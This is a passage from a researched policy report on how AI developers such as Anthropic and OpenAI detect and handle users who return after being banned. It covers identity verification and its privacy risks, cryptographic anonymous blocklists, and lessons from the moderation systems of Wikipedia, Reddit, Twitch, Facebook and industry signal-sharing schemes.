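The main obstacles to outside review are staffing and privacy. Spending half an hour on each of the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received in early 2026 would have occupied more than 200 outside reviewers full time for six months. They would also have seen conversations that users expected to stay with the company. It would be more practical to reserve outside review for people who have already lost an appeal against a link, and to audit a random sample of the rest.

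**Data export after a ban.** Several users who complained about their bans seemed most upset about losing years of notes, conversations and unfinished work. Giving users a copy of their data makes a mistaken ban much less harmful, though it doesn't correct it, and they don't have to prove anything first. Anthropic offers the export on the same screen as its appeal form, so users don't have to contact staff. Its restrictions on some exports make sense where the conversations contain, for example, instructions for a weapon.

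OpenAI's normal export tool requires users to log in, and banned users generally cannot. OpenAI staff directed rvarella to its Privacy Portal instead, but VPNLab.io notes that OpenAI's help pages do not say whether the portal works for deactivated accounts.

When an appeal succeeds, the developer should also record that the two accounts have different owners and remove the user's details from its list of banned people. Otherwise, the same detector may flag the user again, because they will still have the laptop or phone number that caused the false match. If the developer has shared the user's details with other companies, it should tell them about the mistake too.

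## Identity checks and anonymous credentials

Someone wrongly linked to a banned account may have no way to show that they are a different person, though a passport could help. A passport could also expose a banned user who has changed their phone, card and network, since few people can replace their legal identity. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some users for identity documents. Cryptographers have developed another way to apply a ban to a person rather than an account, in which users prove that they are not banned without revealing who they are.

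### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began introducing identity verification in April 2026. A company called Persona checks a government document, often along with a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number.

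Anthropic has been vague about which users it asks for identification. On its help page, it tells users to expect a request when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. In June, however, spokesperson Michael Aciman said the requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that checks can follow access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not said how many checks it had made or how many account closures followed, so outsiders cannot tell how small the subset is.

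Anthropic added verification data to its privacy policy on 8 July, about three months after the checks began. Besides the face template, a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces, the data can include an image of the user's identity document, the document number, the user's date of birth, a photo or video of the user and the result of the check, according to ConductAtlas. The new policy describes verification as voluntary, but users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged may reasonably fear losing them if they refuse.

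Persona stores the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or train its models on them. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps them but has not published the period. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* found no retention period in the help page, and the Miami Herald reports that Anthropic's spokesperson did not give TechCrunch one. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing them.

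An apparently earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude* named Persona as the only other company that would have the data, and said Persona would delete it in line with limits Anthropic had set. The later version drops the sentence about deletion and refers to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural. Users can no longer tell from the page which companies could receive their passport, though Anthropic may only have wanted room to add another supplier.

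It is also unclear whether Anthropic compares new documents with those of banned users. Its privacy policy allows it to use verification data to prevent and investigate abuse and violations of its rules, which is broad enough to cover such a comparison. But Anthropic promises on its help page to use the data only to confirm who the user is, and that promise could be read as either allowing or ruling out a search for earlier accounts.

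### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025, as a condition for using its more advanced models through the API. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current rule appears stricter, as OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access.

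To enforce either rule, OpenAI or its supplier has to keep some record of each document and compare it with later ones. OpenAI therefore probably already links some accounts by identity document, although it presents this as a limit on verification and has not said that it uses the comparison to find banned users.

Failing the check has milder consequences at OpenAI than it might at Anthropic, because organisations that OpenAI does not approve keep the access they already had. But OpenAI says that its staff cannot override a result and that it will not give further details about a decision. A business that fails because of a mistake may therefore be unable to use the newest models and never learn why.

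In a separate process for checking age, OpenAI began in January 2026 to estimate whether ChatGPT users were under 18 from signals such as how long an account had existed and when its owner was active. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can restore full access by verifying their age through Persona. An age check only needs to establish that someone is old enough, so OpenAI does not have to learn their name or whether they have had an account before.

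### How a document exposes a returning user

The simplest method is to compare document numbers. A developer can use a secret key to compute a fixed code from a passport number, then store the code and delete the passport image. If a banned user submits the same passport again, the code will match. If the developer used an ordinary hash without a key, anyone who stole the codes could recover the passport numbers by trying all billion possible nine-digit values.

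A returning user can get round this by using a different document. Someone who registered with a passport may use a driving licence the second time, and a renewed passport often has a new number. The developer can compare names and dates of birth instead, but two people can share both. Among 10,000 people with the same name, with births spread evenly over 60 years, about 2,300 pairs would share a date of birth.

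Faces are a better way to connect a person's different documents. The usual check compares a selfie with the photo on one document. To find a returning user, the developer would have to compare the selfie with the face of everyone it has banned, which greatly increases the risk of a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. If the developer has face templates for a million banned people, each innocent newcomer would match one of them on average, and about 63% of newcomers would match at least one. The risk would be higher for relatives of banned people. Face comparison would therefore be more useful for checking a few candidates already found through other evidence.

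All these comparisons need a document or face image from the earlier account, which most banned users have probably never supplied. If a developer knows a banned user only by an email address, requiring a passport for their next account reveals their name but may not reveal that they were banned. Even if the developer began checking every user, it would therefore catch few of the people it had already banned. To reliably recognize people it bans in the future, it would have to verify users before they break the rules, and so collect documents from millions who never will.

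People who plan ahead can also borrow or forge a document. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, a service that sold convincing images of identity documents for $15. The site used one of these images to pass a check at a cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic and OpenAI may ask for a live selfie and refuse photocopies and screenshots, which makes borrowed and forged documents harder to use. Neither measure stops an accomplice from verifying an account and handing it over.

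### Whom the checks exclude

In October 2026 several Claude users said that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who had paid for his subscription two days earlier and was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Others reported the same problem in Georgia and Armenia. One user received a letter saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed the finding. The letter did not name a violation.

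Anthropic's published rules bar people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and those companies' employees anywhere in the world, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains. They also bar companies controlled by people or organisations from those regions. The rules do not exclude people by nationality, so a Russian working for a New Zealand firm should be eligible, while a New Zealander working remotely for a Moscow firm should not. A passport cannot establish eligibility in either case because it shows citizenship, not location or employer.

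The reports do not establish that Anthropic bans people for their passports. Some of these users may have worked for Russian companies or connected from Russia, and Anthropic may have asked them for a document because it suspected this. EconoTimes describes a Chinese user whom Anthropic approved on 31 October, checked again on 12 November and then banned, while others with Chinese passports kept their access. Anthropic may be treating the passport as one of several signs of location. Passing an identity check evidently does not protect a user from a later ban.

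Some people cannot take an identity check. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject expired documents and digital ones, including driving licences stored on a phone, and OpenAI accepts documents only from countries it supports. Anthropic's earlier instructions allowed people to use a computer's webcam, but the later ones mention only a phone. Refugees and poor people are more likely to lack a smartphone or a current document, and people who lack either are not especially likely to be banned users.

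Some people who have the required documents, such as a woman asking about an abusive husband or an employee wondering whether to report a crime at work, may stop using the service rather than hand them over. A determined criminal has more to gain from continuing and may pay someone else to verify. An identity check at sign-up could therefore remove more of these legitimate users than of the criminals, which is a strong argument against requiring one for everyone.

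### Breaches of identity data

In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that attackers had compromised a customer service supplier and might have obtained photos of government documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The supplier had used the photos to review appeals from people who disputed Discord's estimate of their age. This case is the closest to Anthropic's arrangement, because Anthropic also keeps documents available for reviewing appeals. The Miami Herald reports that Discord later chose Persona for age checks and then backed away after users objected.

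Three months before the Discord breach, Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date, exposed about 72,000 images, including around 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea said it had kept these older files to meet law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. 404 Media reported in 2024 that AU10TIX, a verification company with clients including TikTok and Uber, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year. The login gave access to a system containing links to people's documents.

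The weak points in these failures were a support desk, an old store of files and an employee's password, rather than a well-guarded main database. Anthropic reduces the number of copies by leaving the images with Persona, but an attacker could still reach them through any staff member who can open them to review an appeal. In November 2025 an attacker also took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, OpenAI's analytics supplier. OpenAI said the attacker did not get any government documents.

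People cannot replace their face as they can a stolen password or card. Deleting images soon after the check is the most effective protection, because attackers cannot then steal them. If the developer kept only the keyed code, it could still recognise a document it had seen before. It could no longer re-examine the photo in an appeal, but it could ask the user to submit it again.

### Blocking a person without identifying them

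An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that lets users prove something about themselves, such as that they are not banned, without revealing who they are. Researchers began to design credentials for enforcing bans because websites were blocking everyone who used Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses. Wikipedia, for example, could not ban one vandal on Tor without banning all other Tor users.

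*Nymble* (Johnson, Kapadia and colleagues, 2007) splits the job of issuing anonymous credentials between two organisations. The first sees the user's IP address and issues a pseudonym derived from it. The second sees the pseudonym, but not the address, and issues a set of tickets, each valid for a short period. A website cannot tell which tickets belong to the same user. If someone misbehaves, the website sends their ticket to the second organisation and receives a code that lets it recognise that person's remaining tickets for the day, but not their earlier ones. The next day, the website can no longer recognise the person, so any ban lapses.

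Nymble is fast because it relies mainly on simple operations such as hashing, but users have to trust the two organisations not to cooperate. Together they could connect an IP address to what its owner did. Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007) removed this weakness in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, usually known as BLAC. An AI developer could use their method like this:

1. **Registration.** The user's phone creates a secret number, *k*. An issuer checks something scarce, such as a passport, and records that it has been used. It then signs *k* without seeing it. The user does this once.
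2. **A session.** The phone picks a random number, *s*, and computes a tag, *t* = *F*(*k*, *s*). The function *F* is easy to compute for someone who knows *k*, but nobody else can work backwards from *t* to *k* or tell whether two tags came from the same person. The developer receives *s* and *t*.
3. **A ban.** If the user abuses the session, the developer adds its *s* and *t* to a public blocklist. It still does not know who the user is.
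4. **The next session.** The phone downloads the blocklist and proves that, for every entry, *F*(*k*, *s*) differs from *t*. It also proves that the issuer signed *k* and that the new tag was made with the same *k*.

The proof in the last step is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the developer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A user who is not on the list can always produce it, but a banned user cannot, because the two values are equal for one entry. A banned user also cannot switch to a new *k*, because the issuer will not accept the same passport twice.

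Banning by credential largely avoids the false matches that other kinds of account linking produce. A brother and sister who share a laptop, card and home network have credentials with different secrets, so banning one has no effect on the other. Appeals are also easier. Someone wrongly accused of an abusive session could only deny it under ordinary account linking, but here they can prove mathematically that their credential did not produce the session's tag.

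The main drawback of BLAC is that the proof grows with the blocklist. Suppose, for illustration, that each entry adds 100 bytes to the proof and takes the developer a tenth of a millisecond to check. A list of 1,000 people banned over violence would require a 100-kilobyte proof that takes a tenth of a second to check, which is practical. If each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans from the first half of 2026 were an entry, every login would require a proof of more than a gigabyte that takes 19 minutes to check.

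*SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2022) addresses this by having the user's device divide the list into chunks and make a short proof for each one. The device can reuse the proofs for chunks that have not changed, so it does not have to start again at each login. It then combines the proofs into one. Each individual proof is a Groth16 proof, which takes up 192 bytes on a commonly used elliptic curve, however complicated the statement being proved.

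Combining the proofs safely was the difficult part, because a banned user might use a friend's secret for the chunk that contains their ban and their own secret for the rest. SNARKBlock therefore also proves that every chunk used the same hidden *k*. The size of the combined proof and the developer's work grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds only about one step. The user's device still has to process every new ban, which could be a burden on an old phone.

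Modern phones can handle at least the registration step. In *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA* (2024), Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat report taking 60 milliseconds to prove possession of a signature of the kind governments already use, and 1.2 seconds on a phone to prove a fact from a standard digital driving licence. Someone could use such a proof to register without showing the issuer their name. But Anthropic and OpenAI accept only physical documents, which cannot produce these proofs.

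### Tokens and personhood credentials

Privacy Pass is simpler than these blocklists and much more widely used. A user first passes an issuer's check, such as solving a puzzle or using a recognised phone. The issuer then signs a batch of tokens without seeing them, so it cannot recognise them later. The user uses up one token per visit. In the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (2024), a token is 146 or 354 bytes, depending on its type. Apple has included a version in iPhones since 2022 to spare people from proving that they are human.

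These tokens don't support bans on their own. If someone misuses one, neither the website nor the issuer can tell who received it, so the issuer can't deny that person more tokens. It can only limit how many each person gets. Rate-limited versions do this more efficiently, for example by letting one credential produce a fixed number of unlinkable visits. If a developer allowed 50 conversations a day, an abuser would be held to that limit but could return every day.

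*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2025) describes a design that a developer could adapt for bans. The user holds one token with a balance. When they spend part of it, the service takes the token and returns a new one for the remainder, but cannot link the two. A developer that noticed abuse during a conversation could refuse to return the new token. If it noticed the abuse an hour later, the user would already have the new token and the developer could not cancel it.

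Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, propose a scheme for AI services in *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026). The user deposits money, then sends prompts that the provider can charge for but cannot link to one another. Each payment reveals one point on a line that encodes the user's secret. One point reveals nothing useful, but a user who tries to spend the same credit twice reveals a second point. Two points determine the line, so the provider can then recover the secret and claim the deposit.

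The user also puts up a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a prompt breaks its rules. The provider cannot keep this money, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations. Losing the deposit is more like a fine than a ban, because anyone who can afford another deposit can return. It might deter a reseller with small margins, but it would do little to deter someone planning to kill people.

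Personhood credentials may suit chatbots better. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set two requirements. An issuer must give each person only one credential, and the person must be able to use it under a different pseudonym at each service, so that services cannot compare their records. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, already issues a credential of this kind to people who let it scan their irises.

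Within one service, the person keeps the same pseudonym. An AI developer could link all their conversations, save their history and ban them permanently without knowing their name. Users would keep their pseudonymity but lose unlinkability, though most already use a single account. The developer would have to limit the number of issuers it accepted, because someone with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts.

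| Scheme | What the service sees across sessions | What it can do after abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nymble | Separate visits that it cannot link | Recognise the user's later visits until the end of the day |
| BLAC and SNARKBlock | Separate visits that it cannot link | Block the user indefinitely |
| Privacy Pass | Separate visits that it cannot link | Nothing to that user in particular |
| Personhood credential | One pseudonym per person | Ban the pseudonym |

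Apple has come closest to using such a scheme for an AI model. Its *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) runs the larger models behind some iPhone features. It accepts single-use tokens with blind signatures and receives requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address. Apple's published design does not include a BLAC-style proof that the user is not banned. Brave, a browser company, gives paying users of its AI assistant unlinkable tokens to show that they have subscribed. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have deployed an anonymous blocklist or announced plans for one.

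### The limits of anonymous blocking

Every scheme that blocks people rather than accounts needs someone to check a thing that a person cannot easily get twice. A credential issuer that checks passports would face the same forged documents as Persona and exclude the same people. A breach would still reveal who had registered, but if the issuer and the developer kept separate records and the cryptography worked, it would not reveal what those people had asked the chatbot.

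If the secret *k* exists only on a user's phone, someone who loses the phone also loses access. But if the issuer replaces lost secrets, a banned user can return by pretending to have lost a phone. The issuer could instead calculate *k* from the passport number, so that the same person always gets the same secret, but it could then calculate everyone's secret and identify their sessions. Splitting the calculation among several organisations would help prevent this, as long as they did not collude.

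Stolen and rented credentials are harder to deal with. A banned user can pay someone who has never used the service to register and hand over the secret, and can then pass the cryptographic checks as that person. Limits on use make this more expensive, but perhaps not by enough. With a limit of 50 requests a day per credential, the 300,000 requests that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot over ten days would have required only about 600 rented credentials. Someone whose credential is stolen would also be banned for what the thief did, and might struggle to get a replacement because the issuer accepts each passport only once.

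Unlinkable sessions also hide abuse that is visible only across several conversations. Someone could ask for one harmless-looking part of a weapon design in each of 20 conversations, and the developer would see 20 unrelated visitors. OpenAI, which looks for such patterns, would lose one of its main ways of detecting abuse. A later version of BLAC can block people after a set number of bad sessions, but the developer first has to recognise each session as bad. A stable pseudonym would let the developer connect the conversations, but it would also give the developer a full history of what the person had discussed.

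Anonymous credentials may also provide less anonymity in practice than in theory. A developer can still link a user's sessions if it logs IP addresses or device fingerprints, or charges the sessions to the same card. The user's writing may also identify them. A developer would have to stop collecting much of its current data for the credential to improve anonymity substantially, and users would have to trust that it had.

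Under BLAC or SNARKBlock, nobody can identify the user behind a session from its tag, even with a court order. The developer could still give the police the conversation, which might mention a name or a school, but would often have nothing else to give them. Some older designs, called group signatures, allow a designated authority to identify the signer in exceptional cases. This would make it possible again to refer a named user to the police, but the same authority could identify a journalist or dissident, so users would depend on its restraint and on the laws of the country where it operates.

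In the Tumbler Ridge case, if OpenAI had placed Van Rootselaar's session on an anonymous blocklist in June 2025, she could not have returned with her own credential. But if OpenAI had decided that month to call the police, it might not have been able to tell them who she was. The great majority of bans never lead to a police referral, so this disadvantage hardly arises.

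## What online platforms learned from policing ban evasion

Online platforms have mostly used ordinary account linking, without anonymous credentials, to deal with banned users who return. Their experience is still useful to AI developers because several platforms have had to decide who may see the evidence, how certain a match must be and what should happen to the matched account.

### Wikipedia's CheckUser

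Wikipedia gives a small group of trusted volunteers, called checkusers, a tool that shows which IP addresses a registered account has used and which accounts have used a given IP address. The tool also shows details of the user's browser and operating system.

Checkusers need a reason to run a check. The policy for all Wikimedia projects allows checks to fight vandalism, spam and the abuse of multiple accounts, and forbids using the tool for political control or to pressure editors. On English Wikipedia, someone who requests a check normally has to name the accounts and point to edits suggesting that one person wrote them. Checkusers refuse requests to search for evaders without such evidence, a practice they call fishing.

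Wikimedia checkusers usually publish only a graded conclusion, such as "confirmed", "likely" or "possible", and do not disclose the IP addresses. An administrator then weighs that conclusion with the accounts' editing behaviour. Wikimedia deletes the underlying data after about 90 days, so a checkuser often cannot compare a new account with one that has been inactive for a year.

The software logs every look-up, and other checkusers can read the log. A project that has its own checkusers must have at least two, so they can watch each other. People who think a checkuser has misused the tool can complain to the Ombuds Commission, a volunteer group that investigates breaches of the privacy rules across Wikimedia's projects.

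Mutual supervision fails if the supervisors are allies, so a log is of little use unless someone outside the group reads it. According to Wikipedia, a group of administrators on its Croatian edition conspired to coordinate the kind of abuse they had been elected to prevent, and one of them was a checkuser.

Wikipedia used to publish the IP addresses of people who edited without an account next to their edits. In late 2025, English Wikipedia began giving each of these editors a temporary account, which depends on a browser cookie and lasts up to 90 days. The public now sees an automatically generated name instead of an IP address. Warnings also reach the right person more often because people on the same IP address no longer share a talk page, according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page.

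Vandals can get a new temporary account by clearing their cookies, so some volunteers still need IP addresses to recognise them. Administrators can see the addresses once they accept the access policy. Other experienced editors must meet set criteria and ask for permission. Wikimedia limits access to 90 days' worth of addresses, and Wikipedia tells editors on its temporary account IP viewer page that the software logs their use of the tool.

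Wikimedia has since dropped wording that suggested volunteers should look at temporary accounts' IP addresses only "as-needed", and explicitly allowed them to reveal the addresses automatically during an investigation, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*. But it also banned them from connecting a temporary account to its IP address in the public reason for a block.

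Many more people can see these addresses than can use CheckUser. Even so, Wikipedia has made unregistered editors much more anonymous and can still block them.

### Reddit and Twitch: graded matches

On Reddit, volunteer moderators run individual communities and can ban people from them. Reddit's *Disrupting Communities* rule forbids using another account to evade such a ban. It also forbids using multiple accounts to violate Reddit's policies after a site-wide ban. Read literally, the rule does not cover someone who returns after a site-wide ban and follows those policies, whereas Anthropic forbids the return itself.

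Reddit offers moderators a filter that holds posts and comments from suspected evaders for review and grades its matches by confidence. Moderators can automate the decision with fsvreddit's *evasion-guard*, an add-on app that removes a flagged comment or bans its author about ten seconds after Reddit's filter acts. The app responds only to high-confidence matches because low-confidence ones are "prone to false positives". It also ignores users whom moderators have recently unbanned, so the same false match doesn't undo a successful appeal.

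The app shows how easily a system designed for human review can end up operating without it. Reddit lets moderators choose whether to review cases, and a busy moderator may choose never to do so.

Twitch, a live-streaming site, introduced a similar tool in November 2021 after "hate raids", in which groups or automated accounts flooded streamers' chats with abuse. The Verge (2021) reported that the tool compared a user's behaviour and account characteristics with those of accounts banned from the same channel, and labelled some users "likely" or "possible" evaders.

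Twitch's tool for spotting banned users kept messages from likely evaders out of the public chat but showed them to the streamer and moderators. Messages from possible evaders appeared as normal. Twitch turned the tool on by default and let streamers adjust it or switch it off. The BBC's *Twitch unleashes AI tool to spot banned users* quotes Twitch as saying that "no machine learning will ever be 100% accurate", which was why the company left the final decision to moderators.

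Comparing accounts only within a channel also limits false matches, because the tool has fewer pairs to compare. If a channel has banned 200 people and 5,000 newcomers join its chat, there are a million pairs. A short list of high-risk offenders would limit false matches in the same way for an AI developer.

Twitch said its tool would become more accurate by learning from moderators' decisions. A decision gives the tool new information if the moderator has read the messages and recognised an old troublemaker, but if the moderator bans a user because the tool labelled them a "likely" evader, the decision only reinforces the tool's guess. An AI developer that retrained its detector on reviewers' decisions would have the same problem.

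Twitch later let streamers share information about the people they had banned. Gayming Magazine's *Twitch rolls out Shared Ban Info* describes the feature as a way to keep serial harassers out of several communities. Sharing this information also means that a ban made by mistake or out of a grudge can affect someone in other channels.

### Facebook's real-name rule

Facebook relied more on users' real identities than on matching new accounts to banned ones. It required people to use the name they went by in everyday life, partly because it believed people behaved better under their own names. Other users could report a name as fake, and Facebook could then lock the account until its owner produced identification.

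In September 2014 Facebook closed the accounts of many San Francisco drag performers who used their stage names. Chris Cox, then the company's chief product officer, apologised on 1 October and said one person had reported several hundred of the accounts. Facebook had not noticed this because it received several hundred thousand fake-name reports a week, 99% of which, Cox said, concerned "bad actors doing bad things".

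Even if that figure was right, at 300,000 reports a week the remaining 1% would have been 3,000 people a week whose names someone had reported without good reason. Facebook locked out performers and also Native Americans such as Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota woman whose real surname its staff did not accept. The rule was dangerous for people hiding from violent former partners, since a legal name could help an abuser find them.

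Facebook kept its real-name rule but enforced it differently. It began to accept documents other than government identification, and in December 2015 it started testing a process in which people who reported a name had to give a reason. Users whose names it questioned could explain their circumstances, for example that they were transgender or had a stalker. Facebook had originally put nearly all the burden on the accused person, and these changes moved some of it to the accuser.

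Chatbot users have no public names for strangers to report, so an AI developer is less exposed to malicious complaints. But it would face the same problem of scale if it demanded identification after every suspected match. If people left rather than give their names, it could also mistake their silence for guilt.

### Sharing between companies

A banned user can also move to another service. Companies try to prevent this by sharing "signals", pieces of information that may help other companies find the same person or material. The best-documented scheme is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched in 2023 to combat child sexual exploitation.

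A company that finds such abuse acts on its own service, then uploads a signal, such as a username, email address, web address or file, to Lantern's database, which Meta hosts. Other members can search their services for a match and decide what to do under their own rules. Lantern does not allow a signal to trigger enforcement automatically. Members may share a signal only if it concerns child exploitation, the law and their own terms permit sharing it, and doing so is necessary and proportionate.

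Members uploaded 296,336 signals in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Nearly half were web addresses, and about a third were hashes of known images and videos. The most relevant to ban evasion were the roughly 53,000 that contained account information, such as usernames and email addresses.

In one pilot, a company noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and directing viewers to particular usernames on another platform. The company gave those usernames to the second platform, which investigated them and took action against 73.5%. That rate is high, but the offenders had advertised these usernames themselves. An email address or username found in some other way might be much less reliable.

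Sharing more signals does not necessarily catch more offenders. Members took action against 102,082 accounts in 2024 because of Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* puts the 2025 figure at 31,504, although members shared more than three times as many signals as in 2024. The fall does not show that Lantern became less effective, because the 2024 total came from only ten companies, and one new member searching its backlog can find years' worth of accounts at once.

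The figures give little information about mistakes. In its 2024 report, the Tech Coalition counts accounts that members acted on, but not those they investigated and cleared. Members removed 21,504 signals that year, including 2,466 with account information. The published total combines signals that had reached the end of their permitted storage period with those that no longer met Lantern's rules.

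In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. If a game company wrongly reports a user and three other services ban them, a successful appeal to one of those services does not remove the signal. Lantern requires members to let users appeal and to remove signals that no longer apply, but this helps only if the user works out which company made the original mistake.

The consultancy BSR assessed Lantern's effect on human rights before the program launched. Its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* warned that wrongful account blocks could become more likely because signals lose their context when companies share them. BSR still concluded that companies needed to cooperate to address abuse across several platforms. Its 19 recommendations include time limits for personal data, expert review of high-risk signals, and looking into outside audits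 and access for trusted researchers.

The Tech Coalition checks its members itself. Each year they must train their staff, complete a survey on legal compliance and assess how they protect the data. In 2024, 25 of 26 members passed and the other had to leave, but the checks rely heavily on what members report about themselves. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* states that researchers, governments and charities cannot take part.

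AI developers have joined this system. The Tech Coalition now lists OpenAI among Lantern's 35 participants. An OpenAI child safety investigator sits on the association's board, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*, and Stability AI, which makes image generators, joined the association in 2025. Lantern's 2024 signals included 367 keywords and prompts for generative AI. It is unclear how often OpenAI contributes account information or acts on what others share.

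The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a similar database for terrorist material. Members first shared hashes of images and videos, and later added other material such as attackers' manifestos. Each company decides whether to remove a matching file. Because the database identifies files rather than people, it exposes users less than a list of email addresses would, but it does little to catch a banned user who uploads nothing.

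Outsiders cannot easily check GIFCT's database for mistakes, because a hash does not show what the original file contained, and publishing the files would spread terrorist propaganda. In 2020, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements like GIFCT "content cartels" and warned that a few large companies could end up setting rules for everyone else without accountability.

For an AI developer, hashes are the easiest signals to use responsibly. If a user uploads a known abuse image, a reviewer can confirm the match without guessing the user's intentions. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. A conversation about violence is much harder to share fairly. If one company decides that a user was planning an attack but shares only an email address and the label "violence", the company that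 receives them cannot tell whether the user was writing a novel.

### Whether bans reduce harm

The best evidence comes from bans on whole communities. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 closure of two forums, one devoted to racism and the other to mocking fat people. It analysed more than 100 million posts and comments, and compared the forums' users with similar users elsewhere on Reddit. More of the banned forums' users stopped posting than expected. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

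The researchers measured hate speech by counting words typical of the two forums, so they could have missed new slang. They also tracked accounts rather than people, so someone who abandoned an account and opened another would have appeared to leave Reddit. This is a serious weakness for studying ban evasion, because the data can't distinguish successful evaders from people who quit.

Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums in June 2020. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) analysed 53 million comments by nearly 34,000 users, comparing how affected users changed with how other users changed over the same period. About 16% of the affected users left, and the rest became only slightly less toxic on average, though a small group became much more toxic. The most active users of the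 banned forums also wrote about 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit.

Reddit itself reported better results. After it banned nearly 7,000 forums, 18% fewer users posted hateful content, according to The Verge's *Reddit’s new stance on hate speech shows early progress*. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the bans from everything else that changed in the summer of 2020.

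Banning people can also affect those around them. *Disrupting Hate*, a study by Meta researchers Thomas and Wahedi (2023), examined six operations in which Facebook removed known members of hate organisations. It reports that the organisations' wider audience then saw and produced less hateful content. The people closest to the removed members reacted angrily at first but became less engaged over time.

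Some of the harm moves to other sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to websites their members set up after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but r/The_Donald's members became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalisation. Ali and colleagues (2021) also found that people suspended from Twitter and Reddit who moved to Gab, a site with looser rules, became more active and more toxic there but had a smaller potential audience.

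Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that bans reduce the total amount of hateful material people see, though bans may make a minority of users worse. The studies are much weaker evidence about violence, because none of them measured it.

They also do not test whether detecting evaders makes a ban more effective. Reddit could find out by giving its filter to a random half of the communities that ask for it, then comparing harassment in the two groups over several months. Regulators may get some useful information first. Australia's eSafety Commissioner (2025) has asked services what they do to stop users banned for sharing terrorist and violent extremist material from returning. The commissioner's *Behind the screen* (2025) covers what social media services do to stop banned underage users from registering again.

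### Public posts and private conversations

Much of the benefit of banning someone from a social network comes from taking away their audience, which a chatbot user doesn't have. Banning a chatbot user helps only if the model was giving them useful instructions or encouragement that they can't easily get elsewhere. Banned communities have been found to shrink when they move, but we can infer little from this about a person who switches to another chatbot, which they can do alone and in minutes. A reseller is more like a banned forum, because it may lose customers each time it has to start again.

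Without an audience, there is also nobody else to notice when a banned user returns. If Twitch's tool misses a harasser, the streamer will probably see the abuse and ban the new account. Moderators can also compare the new account with what they remember of the old one. If an AI developer misses someone planning an attack, only the model is on the other side of the conversation. The developer may learn of its mistake from the news, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge.

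This gives AI developers a stronger reason than Twitch has to look for returning users themselves, but it removes some of the protection innocent people have on a public platform. A Wikipedia editor accused of evading a ban can point to years of public edits, and other editors can say if the accusation looks wrong. A chatbot user's evidence is in private conversations, which a reviewer would have to read to consider the user's defence.

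CheckUser's rule against fishing could also apply to AI services. Chatbot users have no fellow editors to submit evidence against them, but a developer could search for a user's earlier account only after its ordinary monitoring found a serious violation on the new one. Nearly all customers would then avoid being compared with banned users. In the Tumbler Ridge case, this would have worked only if monitoring had flagged something on the second account, and it might have missed well-disguised questions.

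A sensible compromise would be to check new accounts automatically only against people banned for the most serious reasons, such as planning violence, and to check an account against other banned users only after it breaks the rules.

Trained people could not investigate every ban individually. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and spending five minutes searching for accounts related to each one would have occupied about 1,000 people full time for those six months. Developers have to automate most of this work, but they could still require a named employee to give a reason before viewing the identifying details behind a match.

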